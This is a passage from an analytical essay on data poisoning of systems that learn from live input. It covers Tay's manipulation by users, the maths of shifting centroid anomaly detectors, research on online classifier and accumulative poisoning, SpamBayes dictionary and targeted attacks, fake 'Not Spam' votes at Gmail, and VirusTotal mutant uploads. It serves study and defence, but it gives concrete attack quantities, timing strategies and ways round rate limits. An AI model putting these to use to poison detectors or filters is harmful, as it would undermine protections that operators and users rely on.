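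Tay's contradictory remarks about Caitlyn Jenner don't establish that the bot itself changed, because it was replying to different messages. Malicious Life reports that when Tay received only Jenner's former name, it called her a hero and a beautiful woman. Later, a user wrote that she was a man, and Tay replied with a similar insult, then agreed with him when he pressed the point. A model with fixed weights also gives different replies to different messages. To find out whether the bot had changed, someone would have had to send it the same message early and late in the day, and even then a difference could have been due to chance or an edit by Microsoft's staff.

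### How much input Tay needed

The explanations differ in how many hostile messages they require and in whom those messages would affect.

| Explanation | Hostile messages needed | Effect on Tay's replies to other users | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | One or two for each post | None | One post, plus any copies that people share |
| Offensive training data | None before the question that draws out the reply | None, as the fault was there at launch | Until Microsoft changes the data or filters the replies |
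| Tay stored new messages and reused them | Possibly one | Yes, for similar questions | Until someone deletes the stored message |
| Retraining | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Users probably dictated most of Tay's worst posts by telling the bot to repeat their text. Several observers saw this command work, it produced the kind of post that made headlines, and it fits Microsoft's description of the attack. Among attacks on newer systems, it most resembles prompt injection. Dictation may well have left the program unchanged for the next user. Millions of people could see the posts only because Tay published them on a public site.

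The Holocaust and Gervais replies need another explanation. The training data is a slightly better one than retraining because it can account for both replies without assuming that Tay was learning live, which nobody has demonstrated. Some retraining may still have happened alongside the dictation, and the public evidence is too thin to rule it out.

Even if users did retrain Tay, the case would not be evidence that poisoning takes a sustained campaign. At its average rate of 100 posts a minute, the bot would have posted about 27,000 times between the discovery of the command and the shutdown. If Tay learned from dictated text, as the ATLAS entry claims, the attackers needed at most roughly that many public messages over four and a half hours. The true number could be far lower, because much of the traffic was friendly or curious. The case also doesn't show whether a smaller group could have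 succeeded.

Thomas reports an anecdote that supports the opposite view. A programmer on the forum Hacker News wrote that his own chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and that he had traced the change in his logs to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversations it was much less racist, though it still relapsed occasionally. The programmer is anonymous, and his bot was a hobby project that probably had so few users that one person supplied a large share of its data. But he could read the bot's logs and knew that it learned from conversation. Nobody analysing Tay from outside has had its logs or known whether it learned that way.

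If Microsoft still has copies of Tay from the morning and evening of 23 March, it could largely settle what caused the posts. Its engineers could ask each copy many times whether the Holocaust happened, starting a new conversation each time. If the morning copy denied the Holocaust as often as the evening copy did, Tay did not learn that answer from the people who attacked it.

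## Detectors and classifiers that learn from live data

Outsiders cannot tell how much one hostile message changed Tay, if at all, but they can calculate the effect on a simpler system that is known to learn from each message. The usual example is an anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic, such as requests to a web server, looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Because normal traffic changes over time, many detectors keep learning after they go into use. Anyone who can send requests to the server can then supply some of the training data.

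A centroid detector is one of the simplest kinds of detector that learn from live data. It converts each request into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and keeps a running average of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point within a distance *R* of the average. If a point is farther away, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the point out of the average.

Suppose an attacker has a malicious request that lies 2*R* from the average. Disguising it as a normal request might stop it from working, so the attacker sends other requests that move the average towards it. The malicious request gets through once the average has moved a distance *D* = *R*.

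### Dragging the average

Attack points outside the circle have no effect, so the best place for one is on the edge, a distance *R* from the current average in the direction of the malicious request. When the detector accepts the point, the average moves toward that request and the circle moves with it. The attacker then puts the next point on the new edge.

How far each point moves the average depends on what the detector remembers. Suppose it stores every point it has ever accepted, begins with *n* clean ones, and receives no more clean points during the attack. The first attack point makes up 1/(*n* + 1) of the new average and moves it by *R*/(*n* + 1). The next moves it by *R*/(*n* + 2), and after *i* attack points the total shift is

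*D* = *R* (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≈ *R* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Solving for *i* gives the number of attack points:

*i* ≈ *n* (e^(*D*/*R*) − 1)

With 10,000 stored points and a target shift of *R*, that is 10,000 × 1.7183, or 17,183.

A detector that never forgets adapts ever more slowly to real changes in its traffic, so designers often give every new point the same fixed weight *s*:

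new average = old average + *s* × (new point − old average)

Each attack point now moves the average by *sR*, so the attacker needs *D*/(*sR*) points to move it by *D*. If *s* is 0.001, moving it by *R* takes 1,000 points.

| Shift wanted | Attack points if the detector stores everything (10,000 clean points at the start) | Attack points with a fixed step of 0.0001 | Attack points with a fixed step of 0.001 |
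|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 17,183 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2*R* | 63,891 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 3*R* | 190,855 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 5*R* | 1,474,132 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

To shift the detector that stores everything by *R*, the attacker must supply about 63 per cent of all the data it holds at the end, whether it started with ten thousand clean points or ten million. For the detector with a fixed step, a thousand poisoned points are enough to cause the same shift at *s* = 0.001, no matter how much clean traffic it has already processed.

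These figures assume that the attacker knows exactly where the edge is. A cautious attacker might aim only halfway out, to be sure that the detector accepts every point. With the fixed step of 0.001, a shift of *R* then takes 2,000 points, twice as many as before. For the detector that stores everything, it takes 63,891 points instead of 17,183.

### Clean traffic during and after the attack

Clean traffic normally keeps arriving during an attack, and it pulls the average back. Let the attacker supply a share *v* of the points, and let the clean points scatter around the original average. Once the average has shifted by *D*, each attack point still pushes it forward by *sR*, while a clean point pulls it back by *sD* on average. The shift stops growing when the two effects balance:

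*vR* = (1 − *v*)*D*, so *D* = *vR*/(1 − *v*)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the traffic cannot shift the average by more than about 0.053*R*, however long the attack lasts. To hold the average at *R*, the attacker must supply half of all traffic. These limits do not depend on the step size, so a detector that stores everything has the same limits but takes longer to reach them.

The attacker therefore gains little by continuing after the early part of the attack. If the attacker sends 5 per cent of the points and the step is 0.001, the average moves half the distance to its ceiling in about the first 730 points, of which the attacker sends about 36. All the later attack points together can only move it the remaining half.

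Sending the same points in a burst works far better. Suppose a server receives 100,000 clean requests a day and the attacker has 1,000 to send. If the attacker spreads them evenly over the day, the average shifts by at most 0.01*R*. If the attacker sends them all during a quiet hour with only 1,000 clean requests, half of that hour's traffic is hostile and the average moves by about 0.63*R*. The attacker supplies just under 1 per cent of the day's data in both cases. The poisoned share is therefore of little use for judging a system like this unless it is measured over roughly the stretch of data that still affects the system.

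After the attack stops, each clean point multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − *s*, on average. At *s* = 0.001, the shift halves after about 693 clean points and falls to a tenth after about 2,300. This recovery doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one malicious request to get through, but one who wants a lasting change has to keep sending attack points. The detector that stores everything is harder to shift but recovers more slowly. If 17,183 attack points have shifted it by *R*, it holds 27,183 points in total and needs 27,183 new clean points to halve the shift.

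One user turned the anonymous programmer's chatbot racist, and months of other conversations mostly reversed the change. The chatbot behaved roughly like the detector with a fixed step.

### When the detector starts rejecting clean points

The ceiling depends on clean points entering the average. But the detector applies the same circle to clean points, so after the circle has moved, it excludes some of them. The excluded points are on the side away from the attacker and would have pulled the average back the most.

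The effect is easiest to calculate for a detector that measures one quantity, with clean values spread evenly from *R* below the original average to *R* above it. When the average has risen by *D*, the detector rejects clean values in the lowest stretch of length *D*, which is a fraction *D*/(2*R*) of all clean values. Those it still accepts are centered *D*/2 above the original average, so each lowers the detector's average by half as much, on average, as when none were rejected. With both effects included, a clean arrival lowers the average by *s*(*D*/2 − *D*²/(4*R*)) instead of *sD*.

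That pull is greatest when *D* = *R*, where it equals *sR*/4. Beyond that point it weakens because the detector rejects too much of the clean traffic. If the attacker's share is above 20 per cent, the attacker's push exceeds the strongest pull and the average never settles.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Ceiling if the detector accepts every clean point | Ceiling if it rejects those outside the circle |
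|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010*R* | 0.020*R* |
| 5% | 0.053*R* | 0.11*R* |
| 10% | 0.11*R* | 0.25*R* |
| 15% | 0.18*R* | 0.46*R* |
| 20% | 0.25*R* | *R* |
| 25% | 0.33*R* | None |

At a 25 per cent share and a step of 0.001, the average passes *R* after about 9,700 points, some 2,400 of them hostile. After about 19,300 points it has moved by 2*R* and the detector rejects every clean point. Clean traffic then cannot repair it, so the damage lasts until someone resets the detector, even if the attacker stops. If the attacker stops at *R*, the detector can still recover, but halving the shift takes about 2,200 clean points instead of 693.

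A runaway attack like this would be hard to miss, because half of all normal requests set off alarms by the time the average has moved by *R*. A 5 per cent share causes far fewer false alarms, but about one clean request in eighteen still eventually sets one off.

The example also makes the ceiling look more fragile than it often is, because the clean values reach the edge of the circle. If they all lay within *R*/2 of the original average, the detector would reject none of them until the shift exceeded *R*/2, and the simple formula would hold for any share up to a third. A designer can create this slack by widening the circle, but each attack point then pushes the average farther.

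### Theorems and tests for centroid detectors

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove general versions of most of these results. They show that the best strategy against a detector that stores every point is to place each poisoned point on the edge of the circle, in line with the malicious request. The shift after *i* points is then at most *R* ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so the figure of 17,183 is a minimum. They credit a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph with first finding that the attacker's effort grows exponentially. They call that result "surprisingly optimistic", since it depends on a detector that never discards old points.

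The paper's own main result concerns a detector that holds a fixed number of points, *n*, and discards one whenever it accepts another. If it discards a random point, the expected shift is *iR*/*n*, the same as with a fixed step of 1/*n*. Discarding the oldest point instead is no safer.

Another rule is to discard the stored point most similar to the new one, so that near-identical attack points would mostly replace one another. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with a memory of 100 points and 500 attack points, choosing each attack point to move the average as far as possible toward the attacker's target. The average still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. It moved faster when each point consisted of more numbers, and with many numbers per point the rule did worse than discarding at random. Real detectors usually need many numbers to describe a request, so the rule would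 probably protect them poorly.

For an attacker with a limited share of traffic, Kloft and Laskov derive a ceiling of *vR*/(1 − *v*) on the shift in the average, and the speed at which the shift approaches it. Their theorem assumes that the detector accepts all clean points, an assumption they call "rather artificial". They then drop it and limit the rate of false alarms instead, for example by having the operator stop the learning when too many occur. In the one-quantity example above, stopping once 5 per cent of clean points raise alarms would limit the shift to 0.1*R*, whatever the attacker's share. They conclude that such limits strictly bound the attacker's gain, and report that experiments with real web traffic and real exploits confirmed that their bounds were tight.

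Their attacker can add points but cannot change or delete anyone else's, which is realistic for an outsider. The attacker also knows the algorithm, the training data and the exact position of the average at all times. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that someone who eavesdrops on the server's traffic sees roughly the data the detector learns from. That is plausible for an intruder already on the network, but much less so for a stranger on the internet, who would have to guess where the edge is. The attacker must also construct real requests that correspond to the chosen points, which may be difficult when each point summarises hundreds of features. Real attacks should therefore need more points than the formulas give.

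### Choosing when to poison

A classifier has to learn more than an average value, since it must sort inputs into categories, but it can also forget old examples or give too much weight to early ones. Wang and Chaudhuri tested which positions in a stream are worth poisoning, using streams of only 400 examples drawn from sets of handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, emails and artificial data. The classifiers began with weights trained on separate clean data and were more than 90 per cent accurate on an unpoisoned stream.

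The best positions for poisoned examples depended on the learning rate. If it stayed constant or fell slowly, and the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, because fewer clean examples followed to undo them. If it fell quickly, they concentrated on the start. By the 400th example, the step size is 1/400 of its initial value under the fast schedule and 1/20 under the slow one, so the last examples have little effect under the fast schedule.

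An attacker who wanted every version of the classifier to perform badly did best by altering a block of examples at the beginning and then more at regular intervals. With the fast schedule, the best split usually put three quarters of the altered examples in the opening block. This resembles the detector with a fixed step, where a burst of poison causes the shift and a steady supply maintains it.

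Even well-timed attacks altered a large share of the data. In the experiments that mapped the best run of consecutive positions, the attacker altered between 10 and 40 per cent of the stream: 40 of the 400 examples for each of the two image sets, 80 for the emails and 160 for the artificial data. Flipping labels alone worked less well for the same number of altered examples, even at the best of three choices of position.

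An attacker without the advance knowledge that Wang and Chaudhuri assume could still save most of the poison for the last few hours, if they knew roughly when the operator takes a finished copy of the model. The finding about late poisoning may therefore be the most useful one to a real attacker, provided the learning rate has not already fallen too far.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) examines how much the advance knowledge helps an attacker. Its attacker knows the learner's starting state, how the learner updates itself and all the data so far, but not what will arrive next. The attacker uses past data to guess what will come, plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next item arrives.

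In Zhang and colleagues' simplest experiment, the learner sorted numbers into two groups and tracked the centre of each. The centres started at −2 and +2, and clean data would have drawn them to −1 and +1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Each attack received a score that combined the distance from the attacker's goal with the size of the alterations, with lower scores better for the attacker. Over 500 items, doing nothing scored 3,643 and the planning attacker scored 1,265. An attacker who knew all the future data did only slightly better, at 1,256.

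The planning attacker made large alterations early to move the centres quickly to where it wanted them, then needed only small ones to keep them there. A short-sighted attacker, which minimised the cost of each step separately, made only slight alterations and never moved the centres far enough. Its cost was 3,372, not much lower than the cost of doing nothing. Results on ten real datasets were similar. In several of them, the planning attacker's total cost rose above the short-sighted attacker's during the first 50 or so items but fell well below it by the end.

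For data drawn at random from a finite set, Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing how common each kind of item is. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items observed, so observing four times as many halves it. One of their two methods works without knowledge of the learner's update rule.

Keeping future traffic secret is therefore weak protection. However, the attacker has far more access than any ordinary user, because it can alter every item before the learner receives it. A company that collects data for a service might have that access, as might an intruder in its data pipeline. Someone who can only add a few items to a stream that thousands of other people also supply may still be sensible to put in most of the effort early and do light maintenance afterward, but the clean items in between would make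 both stages harder.

### Small changes to every label

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, let the attacker change the labels and leave the inputs alone. They model the situation with three functions of the same form. A "teacher" gives the correct labels, a "student" learns from whatever labels it receives, and the attacker has a target function that it wants the student to learn instead. The attacker replaces each correct label *y* with a blend of the correct and target labels:

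*y*(1 − *a*) + *y\*a*

If the correct label is +1 and the attacker's target is −1, then *a* = 0.25 turns the label into +0.5. The attacker weighs the student's distance from the target against the size of the alterations. A number *C* sets the weight given to the alterations, so a low *C* means a strong attack.

For a linear student that learns from very large batches, they calculate where it ends up if the attack never stops. It settles a fraction *d* of the way from the teacher to the target, where

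*d* = *a* = 1/(*C* + 1)

The student learns the blend, but its accuracy collapses suddenly when *C* falls below 1 rather than declining smoothly. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, so that a student matching it would get every answer wrong. The student's weights are then 1 − 2*d* times the correct ones. It gets every answer right at *d* = 0.49, where the weights are tiny but still have the right sign, and every answer wrong at *d* = 0.51, where the sign has flipped.

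An operator who tracks only accuracy would see nothing wrong until the attack was nearly strong enough to succeed. Tracking the size of the student's outputs would give earlier warning, because in this example they shrink towards zero before they change sign.

Small batches help an attacker that has to apply the same *a* to every example in a batch. At *C* = 1, the student's average weights settle 50 per cent of the way to the target with very large batches, about 55 per cent with batches of ten, and 75 per cent when the student learns from one example at a time, because the attacker can then choose the best *a* for each example. Batch size makes no difference if the attacker can set each label separately.

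The attack is much weaker when the attacker controls only part of each batch. With large batches, an attacker who can alter a fraction *ρ* of the labels moves the student roughly 1/(*C*/*ρ* + 1) of the way to the target. At *C* = 1 and *ρ* = 5 per cent, that is less than 5 per cent of the way, compared with 50 per cent under full control. The partial-control result is close to the detector's ceiling at the same share, and for a similar reason, since the student averages hostile labels with clean ones. Margiotta and colleagues assume here that the attacker doesn't know about the clean labels, so it doesn't exaggerate its own to compensate.

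They then tried the attack on real images, with classifiers that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression, a simple linear method, to large pre-trained image networks in which only the last layer kept learning. Accuracy collapsed in every case once the attack was strong enough, and smaller batches again made the classifiers more vulnerable.

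Margiotta and colleagues found that short-sighted attacks performed almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues because the two groups define "short-sighted" differently. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looks one step ahead and can tune how heavily that step counts. In their linear experiments, the weight derived from theory is 50, so the next step stands in for a long future. An attacker without that adjustment would presumably give up too early, as the one in the clustering experiment did.

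This attacker sees the student's weights before each step and can alter labels by any fraction. A user of a rating system can't see the weights, can only choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and controls only their own clicks. The results are also for an attack that never ends, and the experiments ran for 100,000 batches. Margiotta and colleagues note that they did not study attackers with limited time or learners with defences.

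### A collapse in one update

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, asked how much damage a single update can do before anyone has time to react. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for 20,000 updates with batches of 100 images. One poisoned batch then cut its accuracy from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent. In another run, they spent 1,000 updates secretly preparing the network for the attack, after which its accuracy was still 82.09 per cent. A single update on the next batch, which was unpoisoned, cut accuracy to 27.66 per cent.

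The preparation exploits the way gradients combine. When a model takes one step with learning rate *η* on a batch *S*, its loss on separate test data *V* changes by approximately

−*η* ∇*ℓ*(*V*) · ∇*ℓ*(*S*)

Normally the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss on the test data falls. Each preparatory batch shifts the weights slightly towards a region where the product for one later batch is strongly negative, while keeping ordinary accuracy steady. When that batch arrives, the training step improves the model on those 100 images but damages it on almost everything else. Unlike a backdoor attack, this attack does its damage during training, and the attacker never has to alter the finished model's inputs.

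Pang and colleagues got the 72.07 per cent figure only by multiplying the loss on the poisoned batch by 20 or more and then capping the size of the resulting gradient. Without the multiplication, the same kind of batch left accuracy at 83.32 per cent, which is practically no change. Someone who only uploads images cannot multiply the loss, but a participant in federated learning could do something equivalent. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send in their own updates rather than their data, so a dishonest device can send an update of any size the operator allows. The paper also describes the caps on gradient size as part of the federated set-up.

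The effects were much weaker in their simulation of ordinary online learning, where the attacker could make only small changes to the images. One altered batch reduced accuracy by between 1.27 and 2.86 percentage points, depending on how much each pixel could change. After a preparatory phase, the drop reached about 12 points in the best versions of the attack. When the attacker altered only a tenth of the images in each batch, the final update still lowered accuracy by about 6 points, from 81.37 to 75.14 per cent.

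The attack also relies on more than one batch. The 1,000 preparatory updates in the main experiment amount to two full passes through the training images. Pang and colleagues calculate that the poisoned data made up 4.76 per cent of everything the network had processed since training began, but this includes the 40 clean passes before the attack. During the preparation, the attacker could alter all the data, so the poisoned share depends on which period is measured.

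More clean training beforehand helped against a single poisoned batch. When the experiment was repeated with 100 clean passes instead of 40, accuracy after such a batch was 84.45 per cent under the loosest cap on gradient size. The extra training did not help when the attacker had first prepared the network, since an ordinary batch could then still reduce accuracy to 25.45 per cent.

To calculate the preparatory batches, the attacker needs the network's current weights at every step and must know in advance which later batch will complete the attack. Federated learning gives each participant the weights. A user of a hosted chatbot or spam filter doesn't have them and can't choose which messages end up in the same batch.

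The speed of the collapse matters most where updates go live before anyone has tested them. Pang and colleagues consider services that monitor accuracy during learning and intervene when it starts to fall. If an operator tests each new version before release, as Cursor does, even a crude test would catch a classifier whose accuracy has fallen to 27.66 per cent. A drop of one or two points might pass, especially if accuracy normally varies that much between versions.

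## Spam filters and malware databases

The strongest attackers in the online-learning experiments could see a model's weights or alter every item it received. A spammer can do neither, but can send mail to almost anyone. Many spam filters learn from the mail they receive, and spammers profit when a filter fails.

### How a filter learns from words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from emails that already carry a label, spam or legitimate, and gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If *a* is the fraction of spam emails that contain the word and *b* is the fraction of legitimate emails that contain it, the raw score is

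*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

A word that has appeared in only one or two emails is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a default value *x*. With *N* training emails containing the word, and a number *s* that sets the strength of the pull, the final score is

*f* = (*sx* + *NP*)/(*s* + *N*)

To judge a new email, the filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, takes up to 150 of the most telling words that remain, and combines their scores:

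*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*)/2

*H* is the probability that multiplying the same number of random values between 0 and 1 would give a result no larger than the product of the word scores. *S* is the same probability calculated from 1 minus each word score. Words typical of spam bring *H* close to 1 and *S* close to 0, so *I* approaches 1. By default, the filter labels an email legitimate if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if *I* is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

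Suppose a small firm's filter has trained on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. An attacker sends the firm junk mail full of ordinary words, including "meeting", "quote", "scaffolding" and "Henderson", and the filter trains on it as spam. A builder called Henderson then sends the firm an email whose only telling words are those four.

| Word | Legitimate emails containing it | Spam emails containing it | Score before the attack | Score after 10 attack emails | Score after 50 attack emails |
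|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| quote | 20 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| scaffolding | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Henderson | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| **Whole message** | | | **0.015** | **0.56** | **0.97** |

When ten attack emails make up 1 per cent of its training mail, the spam filter classifies a plainly legitimate message as "unsure". With fifty, just under 5 per cent, it sends the message to the spam folder.

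Most of the damage comes from rare words. In the first case, the attacker supplies only 1 per cent of all the mail, but 10 of the 12 emails that contain "Henderson". The filter learns about each word separately, so 83 per cent of its data on "Henderson" is poisoned.

More clean mail helps protect the scores of words that appear in it regularly. With a hundred times as much mail in the same proportions, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many emails for the same effect. More mail does not help with a word that no earlier email contained, such as the name of a new supplier. Ten spam emails raise the score of such a word from 0.5 to 0.95 whether the filter has trained on a thousand emails or a hundred million. One new name will rarely change how the filter classifies a message that also contains many familiar words, but a message with several new names is more likely to be marked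 as spam.

The effect can also outlast the attack. If the filter keeps all its training mail and new mail resembles the old, lowering the score for "Henderson" from 0.81 to 0.4 would take about 6,600 more ordinary emails, more than six times the firm's original collection. Even then, the filter would only ignore the word, not count it in Henderson's favour.

### One per cent of the training mail

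Nelson and colleagues tried the general version of this attack on a filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The emails came from a public collection based largely on the mail of the energy company Enron. They assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail, and that the attacker can write the body of an email but has little control over its headers.

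Each attack email contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. After training on 101 of these emails, about 1 per cent of the training set, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The paper's summary does not separate mail marked as spam from mail marked "unsure", but Nelson and colleagues consider the two almost equally bad, since users must either search a second folder or miss messages. They expected most people to stop using the filter at that error rate, which would let the spammer's ordinary advertisements through.

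An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm than the Usenet list because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real email. When the simulated attack emails contained every word that could appear in the victim's mail, the filter soon classified all legitimate mail as spam.

The figure of 1 per cent understates how much text the attacker supplied. According to the paper, 204 Usenet attack emails held about 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original emails combined. Each attack email was therefore as long as roughly 300 ordinary ones, and the 101 that ruined the filter made up about three quarters of all the words in the training set. A limit on email length would stop this version of the attack, although a shorter list of common words might retain much of the effect.

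The attack emails really were spam, so a careful employee sorting the training mail by hand would have labeled them correctly and helped the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to get the same label automatically. The attacker uses a blacklisted address to send mail that reads like legitimate correspondence. The filter labels the mail as spam because of the address, then trains on it.

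In the targeted attack, the aim was to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of its words, for instance the names of the competing company and its staff, and put them in spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a filter trained on 5,000 emails, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. With 100 attack emails and an even chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time. With 300 emails, guessing only 30 per cent of the words changed the verdict on 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time. (The paper calls the 300 emails 16 per cent of the training mail, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

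Blocking one message seems to take about as many poisoned emails as wrecking the whole filter, but far fewer words, because a targeted email needs only the words of that message while a general one needs most of the language. The targeted attack is also much harder to notice, since the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual. It got past the paper's test for harmful training mail, which caught every general attack email.

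The experiments show how a filter behaves immediately after training on the poison, not how quickly it recovers. The filter tested also relies entirely on words. Nelson and colleagues note that SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, has a similar learner as one of several components, so poisoning the word scores might not change its final classification.

### Spammers who vote on their own mail

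Large mail services also learn from their users' clicks. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described Gmail's spam filter in about 2007. Google kept a running reputation for each source of mail, such as an internet address or a domain, based on how much spam and legitimate mail had come from it. An automatic classifier made some of the judgements about what was spam, and users made others by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labelled mail from sources with very low reputations as spam. Reputations could change very quickly, and the paper calls the process a simple form of online learning.

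A spammer can exploit this by opening accounts, sending spam to them and clicking "Not Spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly used this method on Gmail with "massive amounts" of spam. He counted at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is close to an official account of a real attack on a deployed system. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, and his article follows a talk that Google publicised in Bursztein and Goodfellow (2018), *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web*.

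Bursztein gives no number of reports or accounts for any of the four campaigns. He calls them attempts and does not say whether more spam reached inboxes. His description shows that capable attackers thought mass reporting was worth the effort, but not that they needed so many reports or that the reports worked. It may also give a skewed picture of the attacks, because a sudden wave of false reports is easier to see on a chart than a few well-placed ones.

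An earlier study, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), makes a stronger claim about the effect. It examined four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider, where spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. According to the study, these votes caused the provider's filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. A new detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that had potentially taken part, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

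That figure counts suspected accounts, which may have belonged to many separate operations, so rescuing one sender's reputation could have taken far fewer votes. Taylor and colleagues point out that many people rarely check their spam folder, so genuine "Not Spam" clicks are scarce. If 20 real recipients of a spammer's mail click the button by mistake and the spammer clicks it from 1,000 accounts, 98 per cent of the "Not Spam" votes on that mail are fake. A thousand clicks are a negligible share of the total at a service handling many millions of messages a day, but they could still affect one sender's reputation unless the automatic classifier's judgements outweighed them.

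A large provider can't ignore small numbers of reports. Taylor and colleagues write that the source and content of a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up passwords or bank details, can change hourly. The filter therefore has to learn from relatively few examples. The faster it reacts to a few reports, the easier it is to manipulate with a few dishonest ones. The effect only has to last as long as the spammer's campaign, which may be a single afternoon.

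Poor labels can also come from users who do nothing. If a new kind of spam reaches inboxes and fewer than half of the recipients report it, a system that treats unreported mail as legitimate would learn that most of this spam is legitimate. Taylor and colleagues say Google chose its training examples with rules meant to reduce this problem.

### The mutated ransomware of 2020

Antivirus companies have a similar problem with shared collections of malicious files. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces the entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, says that many samples had arrived in a short time through VirusTotal, a popular platform where people upload suspicious files and see how various antivirus products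 classify them.

The samples were variations on a single file. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they all had the same compile time, which is when the code was turned into a working program. Someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the file's code into different-looking versions. AVID reports that these versions would not always run, and PromptRiskDB reports that most would not. Several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as part of the ransomware family.

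According to PromptRiskDB, these "mutant" samples poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use to recognise the family. An early version of the catalogue entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, makes the same claim and credits the report to Christiaan Beek and his colleagues at McAfee. None of these records gives the number of samples, the size of the dataset or the name of a model trained on them.

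The records do not show that any detector changed. The mutants were made from real ransomware, so a product that matches known fragments of code would have flagged them on the first day without learning anything from them. The label was also not obviously wrong. A broken copy of ransomware is harmless to run, but most security teams would still want to know that it was on their network.

If a model trained on the mutants, it might have learned to associate the family with meaningless code the tool added. It could then have flagged harmless programs that contained similar code, or given too little weight to the features of working ransomware. To show this, a vendor would have had to run the same unrelated files through its detector before and after the uploads, and the records include no such test. They also don't identify the uploader or a motive. Someone trying out metame could have produced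 the same flood of files as someone trying to damage a detector.

This is good evidence that one person with a suitable program can add many files in an afternoon to a collection that the whole industry consults, but it provides very little evidence about how many files it takes to change a model.

### The price of volume

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker must submit more items as the service grows. The table shows how many items make up 1 per cent of an update, the share used in Nelson and colleagues' general attack. It also shows how many accounts the attacker would need if the provider accepted at most five items from each.

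| Clean items in the update | Attack items for a 1 per cent share | Accounts needed at five items each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 21 |
| 1 million | 10,101 | 2,021 |
| 100 million | 1,010,101 | 202,021 |

An attacker using email needs no accounts at the victim's provider, so the second column applies. A million emails is not many for a professional spammer. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, put spam at 90 per cent of all email and traced over 90 per cent of it to botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. The obstacle with the Usenet list would be size, since at eight bytes a word each email would take up about 0.7 megabytes, and a million of them about 700 gigabytes.

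An attack through votes does need accounts, about 200,000 of them in the bottom row. That is too many for a group of friends to open by hand, but it is less than a fifth of the number that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged at a single provider. One spammer may not have controlled all of those accounts, but the comparison suggests that the spam business as a whole could obtain "hundreds of thousands of accounts" even in 2011.

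Spammers can hijack existing accounts, as in the webmail study, or create new ones, and both methods rely on software to do the repetitive work. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers used programs to open thousands of Gmail accounts even though each one required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. The spammers passed the puzzles on to people, some of whom were paid, while others unwittingly helped by solving them to reach content on another site. Once a program controls the accounts, having it click "Not Spam" from each one adds almost nothing to the cost.

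Limits on each user therefore make an attack harder but not impossible. Bursztein recommends such limits so that a small group cannot supply a large fraction of the training data. He also says that rate limits in general have helped create busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, because they make any single account or address less useful.

Limits on each sender have the same weakness. In 2009 a member of a network operators' mailing list, annoyed that legitimate mail was being treated as spam, suggested acting only after two or more complaints about the same source. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers could and would get round this. A spammer with 10,000 addresses can send so little from each that few attract a second complaint.

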